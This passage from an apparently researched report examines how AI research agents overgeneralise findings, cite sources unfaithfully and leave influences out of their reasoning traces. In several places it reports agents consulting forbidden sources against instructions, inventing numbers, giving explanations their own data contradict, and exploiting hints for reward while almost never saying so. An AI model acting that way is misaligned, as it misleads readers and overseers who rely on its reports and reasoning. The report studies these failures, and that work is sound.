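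Another abstract reported that several favourable factors were associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes in women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". This turns an association into a cause, although women who live healthily may also differ in other ways. The classification counts both changes as broad conclusions that the original didn't contain.

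However, the objection doesn't explain why the models differed so much. Given the same simple request and the same 100 abstracts, Claude 2, an older model, produced 19 summaries with broad conclusions, while LLaMA 3.3 produced 89. If a summary had to generalise to be useful, most of Claude 2's summaries should have been useless.

The comparison with human experts also counts against Grawitch's argument. The experts' summaries in *Journal Watch* were written for clinicians who might act on the research, but they did not generalise significantly more than the original articles. The comparison used the full articles, so the result doesn't depend on the cautious style of abstracts. Grawitch could still reply that *Journal Watch* summaries are a narrow genre. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might generalise more, and the news item about their study suggests they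 are right.

The figures are therefore best read as a measure of how often a summary contained a broader claim that looked like the source's own finding but would still need to be assessed.

All ten models are out of date. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same generalisations. He calls this test anecdotal, and one article is weak evidence.

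Some evidence also suggests that the tendency has survived. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, higher than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, whereas the human respondents disliked them. The paper suggests that models may overuse generics because they overrate how credible generics are. But it measured ratings and preferences, not how often newer models broaden a claim when they summarise a paper.

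### Conclusions about a whole body of research

A research report usually has to combine many studies, some of which disagree. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions?*, tested AI systems on this task with Cochrane reviews, in which experts gather the relevant studies on a medical question, assess their quality and write a conclusion. They turned 9,107 reviews into questions and tested eight systems on 268 of the questions, taken from reviews published after the models' training data ended. One system answered only 100 because of the cost.

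An agent with web access could find the review and copy its conclusion, so Jung and colleagues filtered Cochrane's pages, and anything published after the review, out of the search results. They call this setting the clean room. They also ran the systems without the filter, and three of the models without any search tools.

A language model split each answer into single facts, and another compared these facts with the Cochrane review. The precision of an answer is

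(supported facts ÷ all facts) × (1 − contradicted facts ÷ all facts)

Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't settle three. Its precision is the share supported multiplied by the share not contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of facts in the experts' conclusion that the answer covers. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an answer scores well only if both are high.

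| System | F1 without search | F1 with the open web | F1 in the clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research (OpenAI) | Not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| sonar-deep-research (Perplexity) | Not tested | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| sonar-reasoning-pro (Perplexity) | Not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
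| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu (Ai2) | Not tested | 0.175 | 0.145 |

Every system did worse in the clean room. On the open web, an agent can summarise a conclusion that experts have already drawn, but in the clean room it has to draw the conclusion itself. The score for o3-deep-research fell from 0.508 to 0.337, which suggests that much of its performance came from finding the answer. Jung and colleagues observed agents looking up the Cochrane conclusion even when they were instructed not to. However, the filter also removed some legitimate evidence, which may explain part of the fall.

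Searching did surprisingly little for GPT-5.1. It scored 0.332 from parametric knowledge alone and 0.300 after searching in the clean room. A reader would probably trust the version with search results behind it more, but it was no better. (The model may have known earlier versions of some reviews, since Cochrane updates them and most conclusions stay the same.)

True facts that the review doesn't mention lower precision, and missing facts lower recall, so an F1 score of 0.337 doesn't mean that two thirds of the statements were false. In the clean room, o3-deep-research had a precision of 0.441 and a recall of 0.342.

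The judging was difficult too. When two doctors labelled facts as supported, contradicted or neither, they agreed only 69% of the time. The model that did the full evaluation agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

This uncertainty matters most for the study's most alarming result, that 44.8% to 84.0% of conclusions, depending on the system, contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Longer answers have more chances to fail this test. If a judge wrongly marked 4% of facts as contradictions, it would flag about 46% of answers with 15 facts, even if none contained a real contradiction. The true rate could still be high, but this measure is an unreliable estimate of it.

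Models often got the direction of a treatment's effect wrong, misdescribed the quality of the evidence, or gave broad conclusions that didn't distinguish between outcomes. For example, a model might call a treatment "effective" when it relieves pain but doesn't help patients live longer.

Systems also left out 55.4% to 84.7% of the facts in the experts' conclusions. Neither the Kosmos evaluation nor Peters and Chin-Yee's classification counts omissions. Labelling each statement wouldn't reveal them either, because there is no sentence to label when a caveat is missing.

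Tools that the public and doctors already use had similar problems. Jung and colleagues tested Google's AI Overview, Google's AI Mode and OpenEvidence, a medical tool for clinicians, without the filter. OpenEvidence had the highest F1 score, 0.522, while the Google tools scored 0.384 and 0.361. By the same shaky measure, 50.8% to 59% of the tools' answers contradicted the review at least once, although the tools could have retrieved it.

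### Right results, wrong conclusions

A correct result can still fail to support the conclusion a reader draws from it. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested Sakana AI's agent, which runs experiments and writes papers about them. The research topic was how to reduce the carbon footprint of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products.

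In one case, the experiment was meant to improve energy efficiency. The AI Scientist reported better accuracy, but the method used more computing resources, which contradicted that aim. The gain in accuracy may have been real, but it would count as a success only if accuracy had been the goal. To notice the problem, a reader would have to compare the result with the experiment's aim, because checking the accuracy figure wouldn't reveal it.

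Beel and colleagues also found invented numbers in several manuscripts, and coding errors stopped five of the twelve experiments (42%). That figure isn't comparable to the 42% error rate for Kosmos's interpretations, because it counts crashed programs rather than wrong statements. The agent ran on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, describes a subtler failure in newer models, "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". The agents had a simulation of a particle detector and had to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish electrons from muons, their heavier relatives. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, and two other models made eight attempts between them.

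In four of the 20 attempts and three of the eight, the agent obtained a result that held up, but either its own data contradicted its explanation of the result, or it claimed that the result held under conditions it hadn't tested.

Three of the attempts with Opus went wrong in the same way. The agent calculated the share of each event's light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of the event. At 10 metres, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the measure separated the particles well. The agent explained that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light.

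Eulig recalculated the share with a fixed window of one nanosecond and found the opposite, with 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. Electron events contained far more light, so a few late arrivals stretched their duration and most of the light fell into the first quarter of it. At 25 metres, the agents' measure was 51% for both particles and no longer separated them. Someone who believed the agents' explanation would have had no reason to expect this, so a wrong explanation that otherwise does little harm can mislead people who extrapolate from it.

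This happened in three of five attempts when the question was open-ended, but in none of five when the prompt supplied the right formula and the physics behind it. Of all 28 attempts, 21 included an explanation for the final choice of measure, and eight of those explanations were unsupported (one of the eight accompanied a result that also failed). That is 38%, close to Kosmos's 42%, but the similarity may well be a coincidence, because this was one physics task and a single researcher designed it and wrote the paper.

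### How far the results agree

These percentages can't be averaged, because each study compares the models' statements with something different. The experts who checked Kosmos asked whether an interpretation followed from its context, while Peters and Chin-Yee asked whether a summary was broader than the original. Jung and colleagues measured agreement with a Cochrane review, and Eulig looked for conflicts between an agent's explanation and its own data. The same sentence could pass one test and fail another. For example, "The tablet is effective" might be a reasonable inference from two trials, but broader than any claim in either abstract and an incomplete version of a Cochrane review's conclusion.

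The results point in the same direction. Kosmos was less accurate when it interpreted results than when it calculated them, research agents did worse when they couldn't look up an existing conclusion, and agents in the physics task explained results less reliably than they computed them. This is fairly good evidence that a gap exists, but weak evidence of its size. None of these studies gives a separate error rate for extrapolations, so we don't know how often a claim like the one about people over 80 is wrong. Such a rate would be hard to measure, since people and models both struggle to tell the kinds of statement apart.

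Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in Eulig's main experiment, still defended some correct results with false explanations. The studies used different tasks, so they don't show whether models are improving. Peters and Chin-Yee did give older and newer models the same abstracts, and most of the newer ones generalised more, but that comparison ended in March 2025. Developers have since released newer models than any in these studies.

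Better models might also improve unevenly. If a new version of Kosmos made half as many errors in its data analyses and statements from the literature, but interpreted results no better than before, its overall accuracy on the same mix of statements would rise from 79% to about 86%. Interpretations would then account for 55% of the remaining errors, up from 38%.

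## Citing a source, being supported by it and having used it

The experts who checked Kosmos searched for their own evidence instead of following its links. Most readers do the opposite. They click on the link, and if the page agrees with the report, they assume that the report got the claim from there. This runs together three relations between a claim and a source:

- The report cites the source for the claim.
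- The source supports the claim.
- The model used the source, meaning that the source led it to the claim.

### How the three come apart

A report can cite a source that doesn't support the claim. The invented blood pressure report did this when it cited trial A as evidence of a benefit for people over 80, although the trial's oldest participant was 65.

A source can also support a claim without having led the model to it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked to name the capital of Germany and cites one of its documents, which states that the capital is Berlin. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then picked a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. Readers see the same sentence and link in both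 cases.

Some systems, such as Anthropic's, which uses a CitationAgent, add citations only after the text is finished. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design. That may be too harsh, since the CitationAgent could happen to cite the page a subagent relied on, but the citation isn't evidence that the subagent relied on that page.

Finally, a source can lead to a claim without supporting it. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, built a program that answers questions about companies by applying fixed rules to sentences it has extracted. Asked how many people a firm employed, the program found a sentence about salary letters going out to around 400 of the team, and answered 400. The correct number was 450. We know that this sentence produced the answer, because the program records each step and can repeat it. But the sentence doesn't support the answer, because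 it gives the number of letters rather than the number of employees. A language model that misreads a page makes the same kind of mistake, but doesn't leave a record of the steps that led to it.

A citation is faithful if it names what actually led the model to the claim. (Wallat and colleagues' definition also requires the source to support the claim, but it is easier to see what went wrong if the two conditions stay separate.)

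Readers can see whether a report cites a source, and they can check whether the source supports a claim by comparing the two. It is harder to check whether the model used the source, because that depends on what it would have written without it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, explains that even complete logs can't establish this. A log can show that an agent opened a page before it wrote a claim, but not that the claim would have been different without the page. The survey treats a citation as the agent's own declaration about itself, which makes it the weakest kind of record.

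Wang and colleagues also list five conditions that are easy to confuse when checking citations. The examples in the table use the claim about people over 80 and add an invented study D, in which the tablet does not help them.

| Condition | Question for the checker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation presence | Does the claim have a link? | Yes, to trial A |
| Relevance | Is the source about the same subject? | Yes, trial A tested the same tablet |
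| Support | Does the source give a reason to accept the claim? | No, trial A had no participants over 65 |
| Contradiction | Does any source give a reason to reject the claim? | Yes, study D |
| Omission | Does the report leave out relevant evidence? | Yes, the agent found study D but the report doesn't mention it |

A hurried reader will probably check only that the source is relevant, since the link works and the page is about the right tablet. An omitted source is the hardest problem to notice from the report alone, because there is no link to click.

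### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually score support with two measures from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues published in 2023. ALCE gives a model a question and numbered passages, and the model has to cite passages for the sentences in its answer. A natural language inference model, trained to judge whether one text entails another, then compares each sentence with the passages it cites.

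Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages together entail them. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A citation counts towards precision if the sentence's cited passages together entail it, and the citation's own passage either entails the sentence alone or is needed for the others to entail it.

Here is how an answer about the invented blood pressure studies would score, assuming that the checker can do the arithmetic.

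| Sentence | Cites | Entailed? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A found a fall of 6 mmHg. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The mean of the two falls, weighted by trial size, is 4.75 mmHg. | A, B | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| Trial B lasted 12 weeks. | B, C | Yes, by B | 1 of 2 |
| The tablet prevents about 10% of heart attacks and strokes. | A, B, C | No | 0 of 3 |

Three of the four sentences pass, so recall is 75%. Four of the eight citations count, so precision is 50%.

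### Why an inference scores like an invention

Suppose the model replaces the last sentence with "The tablet cures baldness" and cites only trial A. Recall is still 75%, because the new sentence also fails. The answer now has six citations, of which four count, so precision rises to 67% even though the answer has become worse.

This happens because the sources entail neither sentence. Many inference models can also return a verdict of "contradicted", but that wouldn't help, because the studies contradict neither sentence. The 10% follows from the studies once someone grants five plausible premises, such as that the fall in blood pressure lasts for years, whereas the claim about baldness needs a premise that nobody would grant. An entailment test can't detect this difference because it compares each claim with the sources alone. Adding the premises to the test wouldn't help, since the right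 premise would let the claim about baldness pass too.

Another option is to ask a language model the looser question of whether the sources support the claim. The verdict then depends on how much the model fills in. If it accepts the 10%, it has also accepted all five premises, but a simple "yes" doesn't record what they are.

A recall of 75% could mean that a quarter of the sentences are made up, or that they are careful conclusions of the kind the user wanted. An agent that only copied sentences from its sources could score 100%. Rewarding models for this score alone would encourage them to copy, or to put fewer links on their own conclusions.

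### The DeepTRACE audit

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) is the most detailed audit of commercial research agents in this report. It tested nine configurations of public AI search and research tools on 303 questions, 168 about controversial issues and 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

A language model split the answers into statements. It then judged whether each source listed with an answer supported each statement in that answer, making about 80,000 judgements in total. Each answer has two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid shows which sources each statement cites, and the other shows which sources the model judged to support it.

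Citation accuracy is the share of citations where the source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of all supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites. The paper's example has seven citations, four of them accurate, and ten supporting pairs, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Two of the three wrong citations are attached to a statement that none of the sources supports. The third is attached to a statement that another listed source supports, so the model had the right evidence but linked to the wrong page.

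| Research agent | Statements per answer | Relevant statements without a supporting source | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 141.6 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat | 52.7 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 30.1 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini | 23.9 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

Even for the best agent, about one in five citations didn't support the statement they were attached to. The products have all changed since, and the figures are best treated as rough. The judge's verdicts correlated only 0.62 with human labels on 100 test cases. About 15% of the links were unreadable, often because of a paywall, so statements that depended on them could look unsupported. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text.

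Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. At roughly 0.2 citations per statement, an average answer had about six citations, three or four of them accurate. But the audit classed only about seven statements per answer as relevant to the question, and if 97.5% of those had no support, only one answer in six would contain a supported relevant statement. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to irrelevant statements, which seems unlikely because those are mostly introductions and closing remarks.

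The most important limitation for research reports is that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested each source separately, and no single source entails a synthesis. A strict judge would count the weighted mean of 4.75 as an unsupported statement with two inaccurate citations, although both citations would count under ALCE's rules. Some of the statements the audit labelled "unsupported" may be good combinations of two sources.

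### Real quotations that prove little

In September 2026, Al Ameen published an audit of requiring exact quotations, a practice intended to make citations more reliable. Four language models received the complete public records of sixteen invented companies and answered 128 questions about each, such as whether an acquisition was pending. They had to quote their evidence word for word. A judge who couldn't see the correct answers then assessed whether the cited records established each answer.

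The table covers only answers that were correct and whose quotations were all genuine. It shows how many of them the citation established.

| Model | Original records | Records with added articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35 of 54 (65%) | 228 of 253 (90%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 27 of 90 (30%) | 189 of 257 (74%) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 42 of 156 (27%) | 263 of 356 (74%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 98 (3%) | 91 of 190 (48%) |

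Many of the correct answers were "no", and companies don't usually announce that they are not being acquired. A model could correctly guess "no" and cite a real sentence that had little to do with the question. In one case, a model answered that no funding round was in preparation and cited a sentence about the previous year's accounts. The figures improved a lot when Al Ameen added articles that stated many of the answers in plain prose, so they depend on what the records contain as well as on the model.

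Research reports have a similar problem with negative claims. A report might state that no trial has tested the tablet in people over 80. Unless a review has already said so, no source will contain that claim, and any quotation the model attaches will be irrelevant.

One independent researcher did the audit while comparing the models with the researcher's own program. Reassuringly, a second judge agreed on whether the citation supported the answer in 109 of 120 cases. But "establishes" is a strict standard. Some of the failed citations were on topic but not sufficient, and a few of those answers may have been reasonable inferences. The audit also didn't test whether the models had used the passages they quoted.

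### Moving a citation with four words

To test whether a model used a source, researchers have to change what the model reads. Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, which Cohere designed to answer questions from retrieved documents. The model first answered a question from five passages and cited them. The researchers then took a few words from a statement in the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage, it was presumably matching words rather than citing the passage it had used.

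This happened in 12% of cases when the altered passage was a random one, 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the passage for something else. The 57% figure measures how often the model cited a passage with planted words. It doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract concludes that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness.

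The experiment also had no control to show how often the model would have cited those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman TV episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still there.

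When researchers planted words in passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the rate was zero.

The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited 79% to 90% of these after the planting, counting citations anywhere in the answer. Without the planting, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited. A high rate in this version of the test is therefore not evidence that the planting had an effect.

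Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was clearly better at citing, and one was slightly worse. The study could have missed a difference smaller than about seven percentage points, and the agents worked from fixed passages instead of searching. Still, there is no obvious reason why rewarding correct answers would improve citations, since a correct answer gets the same reward even if its link is wrong.

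Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions, but it is safer to say that a few matching words were enough to move up to one citation in seven. The planted words contained part of the answer, so they may have influenced what the model wrote the second time. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the inserted text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. A citation that doesn't move can also be unfaithful, if the model generated the answer from memory and then cited the best match.

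*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) provides some independent evidence for word matching. It examined a model's internal workings as the model answered simple factual questions, and found that the decision to cite relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the passage referred to the same person or thing.

### Removing sources with ContextCite

A more direct test is to take sources away and see whether the model would still write the sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this idea into a method that works as follows:

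1. Split the text in the model's context into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Create random versions of the context, for example 32 of them, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, calculate the probability that the model would write exactly the same sentence as before. The model doesn't have to write a new answer.
4. Convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
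5. Fit the linear model below, where v is 1 if a source is present and 0 if it isn't.
6. Read off the weights. A large positive weight means that the source made the sentence more likely.

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The fitting technique, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero. This is reasonable because a sentence usually depends on only a few sources, and it means a few versions are enough. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough to trace the answer mainly to two of the 98 sentences in the context. The 32 calculations make the method take much more computing than writing the answer, but the same versions can be used for every sentence in the answer.

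Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the weights by removing the sources with the highest weights and measuring how much less likely the model was to produce the original sentence. The likelihood fell more than when they removed sources chosen by similarity to the sentence or by the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each part of the text. These tests used small models from 2024.

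The weights measure how much the model used a passage, which can differ from how well the passage supports the claim. A passage that the model misread should get a high weight even though it doesn't support the claim. A passage that fully supports the claim can get a weight of zero if the model had already learned the fact in training.

### When one source is enough and when two are needed

A linear model adds up the effects of the sources, but sources don't always work that way. Two invented cases show the problem.

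In the redundant case, a journal article and a press release both report that trial A found a fall of 6 mmHg. The model writes this result with a probability of 0.90 if it has at least one of the two documents. In the joint case, the sentence gives the weighted mean of 4.75, and the model needs the reports of both trials, A and B, to calculate it. The table shows the probabilities, with the log-odds in brackets.

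| Sources present | Redundant case | Joint case |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.90 (2.20) |
| Only the first | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.02 (−3.89) |
| Only the second | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.02 (−3.89) |
| Neither | 0.02 (−3.89) | 0.02 (−3.89) |

The simplest test would be to remove one source at a time from the full context. In the redundant case, the probability doesn't change, so both sources look useless. In the joint case, the probability drops sharply whichever source is removed, so each one seems responsible for the whole sentence.

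ContextCite uses all four combinations. If they occur equally often, and ignoring the small reduction that LASSO applies, the weight of a source is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it:

- Redundant case: 2.20 − (2.20 − 3.89) ÷ 2 ≈ 3.04
- Joint case: (2.20 − 3.89) ÷ 2 − (−3.89) ≈ 3.04

Both sources get the same weight in the redundant case, where each contains the whole claim, and in the joint case, where neither does. Someone who saw only the weights couldn't tell a fact stated in both sources from a synthesis of the two.

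The linear model also fits badly. In the redundant case, it predicts that removing one source would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.66, but the actual probability is 0.90. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the predictions on versions of the context that weren't used for the fit, which should reveal a poor fit like this one. But finding out which sources belong together would require testing combinations, and a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 groups of three.

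Syntheses of more than two studies are harder still. If a sentence needs five sources, only one random version in 32 contains all five. With 32 versions, there is a 36% chance that none does, in which case the sentence never becomes likely and there is nothing to fit. Conversely, if ten pages state the same fact, all ten are missing from only one version in 1,024, so each page would probably get a weight near zero.

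The model's training can act as one more redundant source, and nobody can remove it from the context. If the model would write a sentence with a probability of 0.88 without any documents, taking away the page where it read the fact will hardly matter. A low weight therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the page. (Tracing a claim to particular training data is a separate problem.)

Inferences raise two further difficulties. Their bridging premises often aren't in the context, so ContextCite can't remove them to test their effect. A conclusion may also follow from an earlier sentence of the answer, which ContextCite leaves in place. The paper's example is an answer that gives a man's year of birth and then his age. The age depends on the source for the year, but removing that source may have no effect once the answer has stated the year. Similarly, if a report has already given the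 fall as 4.75 mmHg, trials A and B might get almost no weight for the 10% reduction in heart attacks and strokes, even though the calculation started from them.

In a research agent, ContextCite might correctly trace a sentence to a subagent's note, such as "semaglutide cuts hospital costs", without showing what the subagent left out of the note. A developer would have to run ContextCite again on the subagent that wrote it. A reader can't run ContextCite, because it requires the exact context and the model's probabilities, which a finished report doesn't include.

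## Whether the model's written reasoning shows where a claim came from

Reading the reasoning trace would be much easier than running ContextCite. Suppose a research agent writes "no trial included anyone over 80, so I'll assume the effect is the same" before it claims that the blood pressure tablet helps people over 80. The trace then shows readers that the claim is an extrapolation and which assumption it depends on.

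Many researchers treat traces as this kind of evidence. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which disputes the practice, looked at papers that use chain of thought, a technique in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 such papers from one year also treated the written reasoning as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

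A model's reasoning trace may not show readers where a claim came from. The provider may withhold the trace or replace it with a summary, the trace may omit something that influenced the answer, or the final text may leave out something the trace contains.

### Withheld and summarised traces

Users of the main commercial products see at most a summary of the model's written reasoning. According to the Amazon Web Services help page *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Claude 4 models return a summary.

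Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why developers might hold traces back. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Several developers did give raw traces to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot study of risks. Davies and Bearman want similar access for governments, accredited researchers and other qualified third parties, but that wouldn't help most readers of a report about hospital costs.

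Summarizing the trace can lose more information. If the trace contains "I only have American prices, so I'll assume European ones are 40% lower", the summary might read "Estimating European costs", which is accurate but omits the assumption.

Even a full trace can be hard to follow. When OpenAI published extracts from its agents' reasoning in a report on misaligned behaviour, it put "plain-language interpretations" next to them, presumably because outsiders would have struggled to understand the originals.

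Some developers keep their models' complete traces secret from independent researchers, so much of the recent evidence about traces comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best-known research agents run on other models.

### The hint experiment

To find out whether a trace omits something, researchers need to know what influenced the answer without relying on the trace. They can do this by planting the influence themselves:

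1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)."
3. Keep the cases where the answer changed to A.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, the hint changes 200 of the answers, and 50 of those 200 traces mention the hint. The reported rate would be 25%. In the other 150 cases, the hint affected the answer without appearing in the trace. That is 75% of the changed answers, but only 15% of all answers.

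The third step is imperfect because a model may change its answer when asked the same question twice. If ten answers also changed to B and ten to D, then about ten of the 200 changes to A were probably due to chance too, with no influence from the hint for the traces to report. Researchers therefore check that models switch to the hinted option more often than to the others, as the LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on …* explains.

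The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert, or worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The features changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. According to the blog post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this ruled out the naive picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

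Models in 2023 wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to, while reasoning models learn to do so during training. Their traces still often omit what influenced an answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answer in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this in their traces less than 2% of the time.

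Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, the share of traces that mentioned it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied by kind of hint, and was 53.9% for an expert's opinion but 35.5% for an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

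These rates depend on how strictly one defines mentioning the hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

### Whether a source is like a hint

Newer models may simply ignore the hints. The LessWrong post quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 used such clues "substantially less frequently" than earlier models, which made the tests less informative. If a hint has no effect, a trace that omits it isn't hiding anything. (The post itself argues that the tests still mostly work.)

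The experiment also discards most of its data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many models didn't mention the cue then either. This omission needn't count as a failure in a hint study, but it might in a research report. Readers would want to know if an agent had read the invented study D, in which the tablet doesn't help people over 80, and dismissed it without comment.

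Another objection is that most hints are improper to use. A professor's opinion isn't proof and using a leaked answer key is cheating, so training may have discouraged models from mentioning them, whereas a research agent has no such reason to hide a page it read. But in an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, which Young also describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time on 445 logic puzzles. A good source is more like a helpful hint. The experiment tested one model from early 2025 on one kind of puzzle, so it is weak evidence about research agents, but it counts against the idea that models only leave out what they shouldn't have used.

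Traces can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that give the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether trial A found a larger fall than trial B and when asked whether trial B found a larger fall than trial A. Each trace could look reasonable on its own, but something other than the written argument probably determined at least one of the answers. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, but not perfectly so.

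### Cues that arrive through a tool

In most hint experiments, the hint is in the user's message. A research agent gets most of its information from searches and web pages, which reach the model as tool returns (text that another program sends back). Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location makes a difference in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*.

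One study gave 15 open-weight models, including 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, 5,000 prompts with a cue about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The cue was either a direct summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer those views. The same text appeared in the user's message in some prompts and in a tool result in others.

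Gema and colleagues counted a trace only if it contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, which is a stricter test than a mention of the cue. Among answers that matched the preference, traces contained this decision less often for cues in tool returns than for cues in user messages on all 15 models. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces also contained the decision less often for cues given as raw material than for cues given as direct summaries on every model.

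These rates ignore how often models follow the cue in the first place. To include that, the study calculates

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those have a trace that records the decision, then 20% of all answers follow the cue without a record of the decision (0.5 × 0.4). This unrecorded share was higher for tool returns on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

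Part of the gap may come from coincidence. Each scenario has two sides, so a model that ignored the cue would still match it some of the time. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Answers matched the cue 58% of the time when it was a summary in the user's message and 43% when it was raw material in a tool return. If the cue had less influence in a tool return, a larger share of the matches there would be coincidental, and the traces for those matches would contain no decision to follow the cue.

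A user's politics is also a different kind of influence from a clinical trial result. Still, the tool-return condition is closer to a research agent's work than a note about a Stanford professor is.

In one version, the model was instructed to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool returns and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because more cues in user messages went unrecorded. A user who adds such an instruction can't assume that the trace will become more complete.

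### What gets lost between the trace and the answer

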